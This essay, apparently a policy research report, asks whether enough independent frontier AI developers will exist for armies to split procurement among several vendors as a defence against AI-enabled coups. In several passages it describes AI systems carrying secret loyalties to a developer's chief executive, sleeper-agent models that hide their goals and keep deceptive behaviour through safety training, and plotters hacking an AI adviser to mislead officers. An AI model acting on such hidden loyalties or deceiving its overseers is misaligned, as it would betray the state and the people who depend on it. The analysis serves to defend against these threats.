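# Will there be enough independent frontier AI developers for security forces to rely on several vendors?

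## What vendor diversity is and why a state would want it

Vendor diversity means supplying a state's security forces with artificial intelligence from several independent companies, each with a meaningful share of the work. Security forces here means the army, the police, the intelligence services and guard units, along with the AI systems they use. The supply chain starts with frontier developers, the organisations that train general-purpose models at or near the best current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A vendor may be a frontier developer, or a drone maker or software company that builds on a model someone else trained.

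Governments have ordinary reasons to want more than one supplier of anything: price, mostly, and a spare source when one fails. The argument for vendor diversity in military AI is about coups. If machines come to do the work of soldiers, whoever controls all the machines might take over the country with them, and some researchers have proposed splitting the supply so that nobody does. No army has automated its troops to that degree. Military use of frontier models has begun, though: US forces reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's model, in the raid on Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro and for targeting in the fighting with Iran, as Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI.)

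### The check that automation removes

Anyone who wants to seize a government by force today has to win over soldiers, or at least keep them in their barracks. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, builds its argument on this fact and notes that even dictators depend on other people to stay in power. In mature democracies, officers rarely attempt coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies run internally, also says that a traditional coup needs many human conspirators, but that a small group with highly advanced AI might manage without them.

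Officials and soldiers can resist an order quietly, by carrying it out so slowly that it has no effect, or openly, by refusing it. Various commanders in South Korea refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse. An autonomous weapon will not resist an order unless someone has trained it to. A plotter would not need to automate the whole army, because, as Forethought observes, coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

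Earlier military machinery seems to have discouraged coups. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) compared armies worldwide from 1979 to 2019 and found that coups were less likely where forces relied more on tanks and armoured vehicles relative to manpower. Its main explanation is that officers fear a botched coup in which armoured units fire on each other. That deterrent depends on having people inside the vehicles, so a plotter whose forces are all machines would still worry about losing, but much less about asking soldiers to kill their comrades.

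### Counterbalancing with human forces

Long before AI, rulers who could not trust their armies built a second armed organisation, and often a third. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. In *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, a 2020 Hamilton College interview, the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains that the ruler divides coercive power among competing bodies such as a presidential guard, a militarised police or a militia. These bodies report to the regime outside the military chain of command and have access to the centres of power that plotters would have to capture. Saddam Hussein, for example, kept the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard and the Fedayeen Saddam alongside Iraq's regular army. Democracies do it too, and De Bruin mentions India's early post-independence rulers in Good Authority's *Trump wants Venezuela's military to remove its president*.

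There are two plausible explanations for why having several security forces protects a ruler from coups. The first is that several forces near the palace make it harder for plotters to recruit, and to control information once the attempt is under way. The second is that members of the extra forces have a reason to fight back. Members of a guard unit can expect a victorious junta to put them under army command or disband them, so they may resist even if they feel no loyalty to the ruler. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested both explanations with data on many countries and sixteen case studies, and concluded that the incentive to resist accounts for most of the effect.

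Coups against rulers who counterbalance fail more often, but De Bruin finds that counterbalancing does not deter attempts, can provoke them by breeding resentment in the army, and makes escalation to civil war more likely. Some counterweights also fail to protect the regime during a coup attempt. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) find that armies fight worse the more their governments coup-proof them relative to the opponent, partly because units lose the ability to coordinate.

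The analogy with AI vendors is loose in two important ways. First, a guardsman resists because he has a career to lose, and a drone does not. Buying from several vendors makes resistance possible, but one vendor's drones will oppose another's only if their developer trained them to do so and their orders allow it. Second, Saddam's guards all answered to Saddam. Counterbalancing of that kind protects a ruler from his officers but not the country from the ruler, and a constitutional state wants both protections.

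### The recommendation and the threat behind it

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. The standard, given in an appendix, is that even if one provider had subverted everything it delivered, that should not be enough for a coup. Forethought also recommends that the vendors rely on several AI developers between them, both for the AI that designs military systems and for the AI that pilots them. If five otherwise unconnected drone manufacturers all used one developer's AI to design their aircraft and write the control software, that developer could corrupt the drones from all five.

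Vendor diversity is mainly a defence against secret loyalties, where an AI system is built to covertly serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Forethought describes how a secret loyalty might reach the armed forces. A chief executive replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him, and has them train the next generation to serve him covertly. That generation trains the one after it, and eventually a descendant is installed in weapons that pass their security tests but activate on his order.

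An army's own tests of the AI it buys could be inadequate if its auditors have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to the training data and the model's internals. If one developer is far ahead of the rest, it may be the only organisation with the expertise to vet its own products.

In April 2025 Forethought cited proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but judged that this sort of deception was still basic and easy to discover. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes a sophisticated secret loyalty from a simple backdoor, which needs a trigger phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would scheme for its master across many kinds of situations without a trigger. The paper judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to do this, but might acquire them in the near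 future. Vendor diversity is therefore a precaution against systems that do not exist yet, and a state would have to arrange its suppliers before they do.

Using several vendors protects against a secret loyalty most directly by limiting how much of the force it can reach. It may also help detect the loyalty, because developers of similar ability can field systems that monitor one another in high-stakes settings, and they know enough to check one another's models. An audit by a lone leading developer provides little assurance, since the AI performing it may share the loyalty it is looking for. These detection benefits depend on the developers being roughly equal in ability. A second vendor two years behind the first still reduces the first one's share of the force, but it may be no help in detecting a loyalty in the first one's models.

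Forethought concedes that a single national AI project might ease the race between companies, leave more room for safety work, and keep model weights (a model's trained parameters) safer from theft. Davidson and his co-authors think the risk of coups weighs against centralising, but they call the overall balance complex.

### What several vendors cannot fix

Using several vendors does not prevent a head of state from staging a coup if the ministry orders systems that obey the head of state and every vendor delivers them as specified. Drones from three companies would surround the parliament as readily as drones from one. The fault would lie in the command structure, not in any secret loyalty. Forethought argues more generally that even a perfectly aligned AI is catastrophic if it loyally serves someone staging a coup.

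The remedies for this are different. Forethought proposes that AI systems follow the law and that no single person be able to direct enough of them to take power. Orders would pass down through many officers or need approval from several high-ranking officials, possibly with a judicial veto. Vendor diversity might still help a little, because a president who wants unconditional obedience would have to get it from several companies, any of which could refuse or go public. But companies might give in to pressure from their largest customer, so it would be unwise to rely on this.

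Vendor diversity protects partly against hacking. If one developer's AI designs most of an army's systems, it may reuse the same software in them, and an attacker could then compromise most of them through a few vulnerabilities. Using separate developers makes this less likely, but it offers less protection against an attacker with a large lead in offensive cyber capability, who could find different vulnerabilities in many systems at once. Vendor diversity offers no protection against a secret build-up, in which a person with exclusive access to AI that can design and manufacture weapons raises a private force outside the normal purchasing process.

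### When two vendors count as two

All of this assumes that the vendors are independent. Two companies are independent, for present purposes, when no single owner, base model, input supplier or authority can disable or misdirect both. That gives five tests:

1. **Ownership.** No person or parent company can give orders to both.
2. **Base models.** Each vendor's AI descends from a model that a different developer trained. This covers the AI that writes the code as well as the AI that flies the drone.
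3. **Inputs.** The two do not rely on the same chips, data centres, training data or investors to the point where one supplier could cripple both.
4. **Control of deployment.** Different people hold the power to install updates, change instructions and switch systems off.
5. **Common authority.** No one office, whether a ministry, a ruling party or a commander, can direct both at once.

Two subsidiaries of one firm count as a single vendor for the purpose of preventing a coup, because they have the same owner. They may have different names, different staff and even separately trained models, but the parent's chief executive can order both to build the same hidden loyalty into their models.

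Two firms that use the same base model also count as one vendor against the main threat that vendor diversity is meant to address, though this is harder to see from the outside. The firms may have different owners, compete fiercely, and each train the model further for their own products. But if the original developer planted a loyalty in the model, both may inherit it. Further training will not necessarily remove it. In an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which Forethought cites, deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training.

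Whether two labs that share something count as separate vendors depends on what the shared element can do and who controls it. Two labs that train their own models but run them in the same company's cloud are not independent in their inputs. The cloud company could shut down both models, perhaps just when one should be resisting the other. Secretly retraining both to serve a new master would be much harder than shutting them down, so the labs probably count as two vendors against a secret loyalty planted by either lab, but they count as one against an outage or a plotter inside the cloud company.

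Few real vendors would pass all five tests if they were applied strictly. The blogger prue (2025) warned in *AI in Government* that leading models share much of their architecture and training data, so a flaw in one may appear in several, and that the vast majority of advanced AI work runs on Nvidia's chips. The fifth test is even harder to pass, because any government has some legal power over every company on its soil. It makes more sense to treat independence as a matter of degree and to ask how many vendors a single act could affect through each shared dependency.

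### Measuring concentration

The remaining vendors' market shares matter as well as their number, because a company that supplies two per cent of the drones is unlikely to stop anybody. Economists' standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, which reaches its maximum of 1 in a monopoly. One divided by the index gives the effective number of suppliers, which is how many equal-sized suppliers would produce the same concentration.

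| Vendors' shares (per cent) | Sum of squares | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 80, 10, 10 | 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 80, 20 | 0.64 + 0.04 | 0.68 | 1.5 |

The first two rows both describe three vendors, but the second arrangement is as concentrated as one with about one and a half suppliers of equal size. The third row shows why vendors have to be tested for independence before concentration is calculated. It repeats the 50, 30, 20 case after the two largest vendors are found to use the same base model.

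Researchers who study coups already use the same formula. *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, by Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, applies it to the personnel of a country's rival ground forces, where a value of 1 means that only one effective force exists. Competition authorities also use the index, usually on a scale up to 10,000. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page classes markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five equal vendors would score 2,000 and so exceed that threshold, but it concerns market power and has no particular bearing on coups.

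For AI vendors, the difficult part is deciding what to measure each vendor's share of. Contract value is the easiest figure to find, but it is a poor guide because a company can earn a great deal from office software and control no weapons. The share of armed systems that a vendor's models could direct would be a better measure, but it doesn't account for where those systems are deployed. A small vendor whose systems guard the presidential palace may matter more than a large one whose systems patrol a distant border.

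### Four views of the supply

A ministry's choice of vendors is limited by how many developers exist, and forecasts of that number differ widely. Some expect competition to leave only one or two frontier developers, as training costs rise and the leader uses its own AI to extend its lead (Forethought leans this way). Others expect several to persist, because rivals keep catching up and investors and customers keep paying for alternatives. A third group thinks governments will determine the number, by merging laboratories into a national project or by supporting the ones they favour. A fourth view is that the number of frontier developers matters less than it seems, because vendors can build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

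## How many independent vendors a balance needs

A defence ministry cannot judge whether two or six frontier developers would be enough until it knows how many it needs. That number depends on how much of the force a plotter must control, and on how likely several vendors are to be compromised at the same time.

### How much of the force a plotter needs

The few battalions that Forethought mentions can be enough for a coup if everyone else stays out of the way, and sometimes plotters don't even need to move those. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book on counterbalancing, quotes her as saying that some plotters coordinate so well beforehand that they can simply announce they have taken power.

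AI could help plotters keep other people from resisting a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army has several AI advisers, but most officers use the best one. Plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the military backs the coup and that the coup is already over. Forethought also expects plotters who stage a coup by hacking to disable some systems while they seize others. A plotter who controls a third of the drones and can ground the rest for a day is in much the same position as one who controls them all.

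Adding vendors makes the country safer if one vendor's machines would have to defeat the other vendors' machines to take power. If one vendor's machines could take power alone, adding vendors increases the risk, because each new vendor is another company that could betray the country.

### A worked example

Suppose a given vendor's systems have a 5 per cent chance of obeying a plotter. (The figure is made up, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one.) A state with a single vendor then has a 5 per cent chance of losing its whole force to the plotter.

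Now suppose the state has three vendors with equal shares, and that one vendor's loyalty has no bearing on another's. The chances are:

- at least one compromised vendor: 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 per cent
- two or more: (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) + 0.05³ = 0.7 per cent
- all three: 0.05³ = 0.01 per cent

If a coup requires two thirds of the force, the risk falls from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If one third is enough, the risk nearly triples. The table below shows the same calculation for other numbers of vendors.

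| Equal vendors | Chance that a plotter controls at least one vendor (per cent) | At least half the force | The whole force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 1.4 | under 0.001 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 0.1 | under 0.001 |

The figures for half the force do not fall steadily as vendors are added. Two vendors do worse than one, because if either is compromised, the loyal machines no longer outnumber the disloyal ones. Four do slightly worse than three, because in both cases it takes two compromised vendors to reach half the force, and there are more possible pairs among four vendors than among three.

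Whether relying on three companies is safe depends on where the ministry deploys their robots. If one company's robots guard the presidential palace and another's guard parliament, a plotter may need only the palace vendor. If robots from all three companies guard each building, the plotter needs two of the vendors.

The example also assumes that each vendor's risk stays at 5 per cent however many vendors there are, but adding vendors could raise or lower it. A ministry with three suppliers might vet each one less carefully, which would raise the risk. Even so, each vendor's risk would have to reach about 13.5 per cent before a plotter was as likely to control two of the three as to control the single vendor in the original arrangement. On the other hand, Forethought suspects that many would-be plotters are opportunists, who act only if they happen to get a clear chance. A chief executive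 who supplies a third of the drones has less of a chance than one who supplies them all, and so has less reason to plant a loyalty.

Even where having three vendors prevents a coup, it may not prevent fighting. In this example, there is a 13.5 per cent chance that exactly one of the three is compromised. The other two vendors' systems should then win, but they might have to fight in the capital.

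### When vendors fail together

These figures all assume that the vendors' risks are separate. Reliability engineers often relax this assumption by splitting each component's risk into a part unique to it and a part shared with the others. A shared cause might be a stolen key that can push updates to every vendor's machines, or a chip that all the vendors use.

If a tenth of each vendor's 5 per cent risk is of this kind, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a single event compromises all three vendors, and each vendor still has a separate risk of about 4.5 per cent. The chance of at least one compromised vendor falls slightly, to 13.4 per cent. The chance of two or more rises from 0.7 to about 1.1 per cent, and the chance of losing all three rises fortyfold, from about 0.01 to about 0.5 per cent.

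Adding vendors does not reduce the risk they all share. With five vendors, the chance of losing at least half the force is 0.1 per cent if their risks are separate, but about 0.6 per cent if a tenth of the risk is common to all of them. Even a hundred vendors would not bring that second figure below 0.5 per cent. Once a state has a handful of vendors, it gains more by removing the risks they share than by finding another vendor.

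### What the studies of human forces found

Rulers have tried a version of this with human soldiers for decades, and political scientists have studied whether it works. Much of the early evidence came from case studies. James Quinlivan's 1999 article *Coup-Proofing* described how long-lasting Middle Eastern regimes, including Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, built parallel armed forces to check, or counterbalance, their regular armies. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, criticizes many earlier studies for looking at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in office, which makes it hard to know whether counterbalancing kept them there.

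Comparing many countries has a different problem, because the rulers who divide their forces tend to be the ones most at risk of a coup. In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, Belkin and Schofer (2003) built an index of coup risk from the strength of a country's civil society, the legitimacy of its regime and whether it had had a successful coup in the previous ten years. They compared this with an index of counterbalancing, which measures how far a country divides its forces, for 124 countries between 1966 and 1986. Each extra point of coup risk was associated with a counterbalancing score about 0.3 points higher, on an index with a standard deviation of 1.7.

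Belkin and Schofer did not test whether counterbalancing works, but their result is a reason to distrust simple comparisons between countries. Such a comparison would find many coups in countries with several armies, even if having several armies helped prevent coups, because countries at high risk of a coup are more likely to have them.

*The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015) is the study that comes closest to giving an optimal number. Using data for 1975 to 1999, Böhmelt and Pilster found that the risk of a coup attempt fell as a country divided its forces, was lowest at about two equally strong organisations, and could rise again after that. They expected the same pattern for whether coups succeeded but did not find robust support for it.

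The result is about attempts, while the case for several AI vendors rests mainly on defeating an attempt once it has begun, so the result doesn't show that two vendors are best. The data also offer little evidence about larger numbers. The country averages that Böhmelt and colleagues map run from an effective number of 1 to just under 3, and hardly any state has tried the equivalent of four or five equal armies for long.

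Other researchers using similar measures have reached different conclusions. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, studied a global sample from 1961 to 2000 and concluded that counterbalancing was effective. But *Coup-Proofing: Latent Concept and Measurement* reports that Powell found no significant link between the effective number of ground forces and either coup attempts or their outcomes, and that the protective effect appeared when he measured whether a country had any paramilitary forces. If that is right, having a counterweight may matter more than how evenly a ruler divides the troops.

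De Bruin has the richest data, covering security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, and found fewer successful coups but no fewer attempts. Twelve of the sixteen attempts she examined closely failed. She also checked whether the army's strength might explain the pattern and found only weak correlations.

De Bruin found in a 2018 article that creating a new counterweight raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. In her book, new militias and intelligence services were associated with more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

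A coup researcher who reviewed De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) writes that his own work left him unimpressed with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups. He also wanted to see whether the book's result on coup success would hold under other measures of counterbalancing. That seems reasonable, since findings on coup attempts vary a lot depending on the measure researchers use.

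### How far this carries over to AI

De Bruin found that counterweights work mainly by resisting. This is encouraging for a state with several AI vendors, but it does not show how many vendors the state needs.

The finding about resentment probably carries over less well because drones don't feel resentment, though their human commanders might. A fleet of robots that reports to the president outside army command could annoy generals as much as a new militia would. De Bruin's finding on escalation seems more worrying for AI. She contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with an attempt there in 1965 that turned into a civil war. Two fleets of autonomous weapons from rival vendors might escalate faster than people do.

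The countries in these studies are also unlike the ones that build frontier AI. In Belkin and Schofer's data for 1960 to 2000, the quarter of cases with the highest coup risk had a coup or attempted coup about once every seven years, compared with about once every 195 years in the quarter with the lowest risk. The United States had none. De Bruin says her book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has, not rulers who seize extra power for themselves.

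Her definition also requires that a coup originate within the regime. A chief executive who builds a secret loyalty into an army's drones is outside the regime, so the historical data excludes the main threat that vendor diversity is meant to counter.

### Whether separately built systems fail separately

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. If several teams write the same program independently and a computer takes a majority vote of their outputs, the result should be far more reliable than any single version, so long as the versions make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, for a simple missile-defence problem, and ran every program on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs much more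 often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because different students got the same hard parts of the problem wrong.

Something similar happens with language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Two good models will agree most of the time simply because both are right, so the researchers counted how often a pair chose the same wrong answer, using only questions that both models got wrong.

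On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Every pair of models on that leaderboard agreed more often than chance.

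Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered much more. By the paper's estimates, agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The models an army would most want to buy are therefore the ones whose mistakes overlap the most.

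Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two companies. There may be an innocent explanation, but a ministry that counted vendors by the names on its contracts would have counted two without asking why their models' wrong answers matched.

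A hiring simulation in the same paper shows how correlation reduces the benefit of using many models. Twenty firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 per cent. Part of this gap must be because the models correctly agree that some applicants are a poor fit, so it overstates the problem of shared errors, but applicants still had far fewer than twenty independent chances.

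None of these numbers can go straight into the worked example. They measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at the same time. More importantly, they measure mistakes on exam questions rather than betrayal. If a chief executive plants a secret loyalty in his own company's model, a rival's model does not acquire it just because the two get the same questions wrong.

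Correlated errors matter for accidents. The blogger prue imagines AI systems from several labs all misreading the same minor military drills as preparation for war. Correlated errors may also matter for attacks, if a trick that fools one vendor's model tends to fool the others.

Shared mistakes also weaken the idea that rival models can check each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader marked wrong answers as right wherever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family. An AI auditor might miss a planted loyalty for a similar reason, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

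So the assumption that a tenth of the risk is shared between vendors is a guess, and nothing in these experiments suggests it is too high.

### Two, three or four vendors

Two vendors are enough to end a monopoly, and a plotter who wants to control the whole force has to corrupt both. But if the two vendors' fleets are equally strong and one becomes disloyal, the result may be a deadlock. If each vendor's systems report that the other's are disloyal, a minister has no third vendor's systems to consult and may have very little time to find out which report is false.

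With three equal vendors, two loyal ones can outvote a single traitor. But there is no spare, so if a vendor goes bankrupt, withdraws its model or turns out to be corrupt, the state has only two until it finds a replacement, which could take years.

The argument for four vendors comes from computer science. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published the Byzantine generals problem, in which a group of generals must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors, who may send different messages to different colleagues. To guarantee that the loyal generals agree despite *f* traitors, the group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members, which means four generals for one traitor and seven for two.

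This result applies to AI vendors if their machines have to decide among themselves, without a trusted human, whether a coup is under way and whom to resist. It is about reaching agreement, not about who would win a fight. It also depends on traitors being able to misreport what others told them. Lamport and his colleagues showed that fewer generals are needed for the loyal ones to agree if messages arrive reliably and carry unforgeable signatures. Modern armies have digital signatures, so a state that protects its signing keys and keeps a reliable channel to human commanders probably doesn't need a fourth vendor for this reason, though it might well want one as a spare.

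A reasonable working threshold is three independent vendors, each supplying less than half of the armed systems. This should hold across the whole force and at each place where a coup would succeed or fail, such as the seat of government and the main command centres.

The limit on the largest share has to be separate from the effective number of suppliers, because that number can be misleading. If one company supplies half the force and ten others supply 5 per cent each, the effective number is 3.6, but the largest company could still use its half to fight all the others to a standstill.

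The threshold holds only if at most one vendor turns disloyal at a time, which requires that the vendors pass the previous section's tests of independence and that few things could turn several of them at once. It also requires that a plotter cannot win with one vendor's machines alone or by switching off everyone else's, and that the loyal vendors' systems will resist and are good enough to do so even against the best vendor's. A state that expects to lose a supplier now and then should start with four vendors. If a plotter could turn two at once, the same majority rule would require five of equal size.

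## The case that competition will leave one or two frontier developers

If the AI market can support only one or two frontier developers, a ministry cannot buy from three independent ones, however it writes its contracts. People who expect this outcome point to the rising cost of training and the chance that the leader's own AI will extend its lead.

### Natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Economists write the condition as C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is one firm's cost of producing the total quantity Q, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts two firms would produce if they split that total.

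A natural monopoly usually arises when fixed costs are high and each extra customer costs little to serve. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone built a second factory, the two owners would undercut each other until the price barely covered the cost of making one more ball, and neither would recover the cost of building their factory.

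A frontier AI developer pays to train a model once, and each answer the model gives afterwards costs little. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued that these economies of scale could concentrate the market. They also found economies of scope, which are savings from making several products together. The same model can edit text, write code and help diagnose patients, so a company that has trained it for one industry can enter another for little more than the cost of adapting it.

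Users may add to the leader's advantage, because a better model attracts more of them and the developer can train on their data to improve the model again. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman made similar arguments about fixed costs and user data, and called for regulation before a monopoly forms. Korinek and Vipra add that people get used to one system and find switching a nuisance.

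None of this had reduced the number of competitors by October 2024. In *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of the paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before. Competition was so fierce that, according to some observers, the leading labs barely covered the cost of running their models. That was good for customers, but a company that only covers its running costs has no earnings left to pay for its next model. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, which summarises an earlier draft by Korinek and Vipra, describes a possible future in which one or two providers control a significant part of the economy.

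### What reasoning models changed

Goldstein and Salib object that these analyses, along with Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk's 2024 RAND evaluation of natural-monopoly conditions, predate reasoning models. Developers improve reasoning models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and training reinforces the reasoning that worked. This requires well-built practice environments more than a large number of users. Goldstein and Salib therefore doubt that user data will give the leader a lasting advantage.

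That seems right, and it weakens the comparison with social media. But it barely weakens the argument from fixed costs, because building the environments and running a model through them are themselves fixed costs.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that fixed costs are small relative to the market. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the $13 billion or more that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. But staying at the frontier costs far more than one training run, because a developer must also pay for experiments and for the next model while it sells the current one. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

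Their other main argument is that followers can cheaply match what the leaders could do about six months earlier. This would help a second tier of companies survive but would not add companies at the frontier.

### How many developers the market can pay for

A rough ceiling on the number of frontier developers is:

revenue × margin ÷ yearly cost of staying at the frontier

Here, revenue is the whole market's revenue, and margin is the share of it left after companies pay to run their models for customers. The figures below are made up.

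| Case | Revenue ($bn) | Margin (per cent) | Yearly cost per firm ($bn) | Firms the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 50 | 25 | 4 |
| Revenue doubles, cost triples | 400 | 50 | 75 | 2 |
| The same, with a price war | 400 | 20 | 75 | 1 |
| Revenue triples, cost doubles | 600 | 50 | 50 | 6 |

In the second case the market has doubled in size but supports half as many firms, because costs grew faster than revenue. (The exact answer is 2.7, and the third firm would lose money.)

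The AI market is growing fast, but it may still not have room for every frontier developer. The cost of staying at the frontier depends on what the leading company decides to spend, not just on the technology, and a company that earns more can spend more. The economist John Sutton studied industries in which companies compete through research or advertising. He found that these industries can stay concentrated as they grow, because the leaders raise their spending along with the market.

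Chip manufacturing is a discouraging precedent. The blogger tmychow notes in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make the advanced chips of the time. By 2020 only three could make 7-nanometre chips, and tmychow now puts the Taiwanese company TSMC alone at the frontier. Computing power for frontier AI models has grown much faster, about fourfold a year, according to Korinek and Vipra. Extrapolating from GPT-4, tmychow estimated that a leading training run in 2028 would need a data centre costing between $152 billion and $304 billion.

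The prediction depends on continued returns from extra computing power. If those returns shrink, tmychow expects each lab to find its own niche and several to survive.

### Which way the ratio is moving

So far, the ratio has been rising at the two companies with the most detailed accounts. The last column below shows how many times over each company could have paid for its own research from its sales, after the cost of serving customers.

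| Company and period | Revenue left after serving customers ($bn) | Research spending ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1.05 | 7.81 | 0.1 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 5.57 | 19.18 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 0.14 | at least 1.20 | 0.1 at most |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 13.91 | at least 5.93 | 2.3 at most |

Anthropic's figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. They make the company's finances look better than they are because the research column covers only computing, not salaries. With all costs included, Anthropic roughly breaks even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

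OpenAI is further from being profitable. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of about $10 billion.

Despite the price war that worried people in 2024, Anthropic still charges more than it costs to run its models. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. That margin may not last, since OpenAI has been cutting the prices of its latest models to win customers.

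Future costs look less favourable. By its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the largest deals will together cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. If two thirds of that computing goes to research, as it did in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research will cost about $68 billion a year before salaries.

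At an 85 per cent margin, a developer would need about $80 billion in yearly revenue to cover that. Two such developers would need $160 billion between them, and three would need $240 billion. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is only about $108 billion.

This comparison is harsh because it sets future costs against present revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in one quarter, so it might reach $80 billion a year very soon. The revenue total also leaves out what Google and others earn from AI. And Anthropic can reduce its costs by leaving its deal with SpaceXAI, which accounts for more than a third of the $103 billion and which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Still, if every frontier developer has to spend this much, the market must grow a lot before it can support three of them.

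Developers can also exceed the ceiling for as long as investors or a parent company pay the difference. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026, and Anthropic's listing and an accompanying private sale of shares raised $107 billion. Google can use its advertising profits. If investors stop funding developers, those with neither a profitable product nor a rich parent company are most at risk.

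### When a small lead grows

The second argument for concentration would apply even if money were plentiful. In what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, a leading lab uses its AI to develop the next generation faster, that generation speeds up work on the one after it, and the lab pulls far ahead.

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader on the same path. If each company's AI doubles in ability every 12 months, the leader's is always about 1.4 times as capable. If better AI instead speeds up the research, each doubling might take 20 per cent less time than the one before. The first would take 12 months, the second 9.6 and the third 7.7. When the follower completes its fifth doubling, it is still six months behind, but the leader's AI is about three times as capable.

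So a developer's lead can grow in capability even if it stays the same length in time. The lead would also lengthen if the developer had more chips than its rivals or kept its best methods secret. But if research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, and a six-month lead gives a smaller and smaller advantage.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the leading developers are at least trying to start such a loop. OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has in total, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, could get only 16,000, and expected the shortage to last at least three years.

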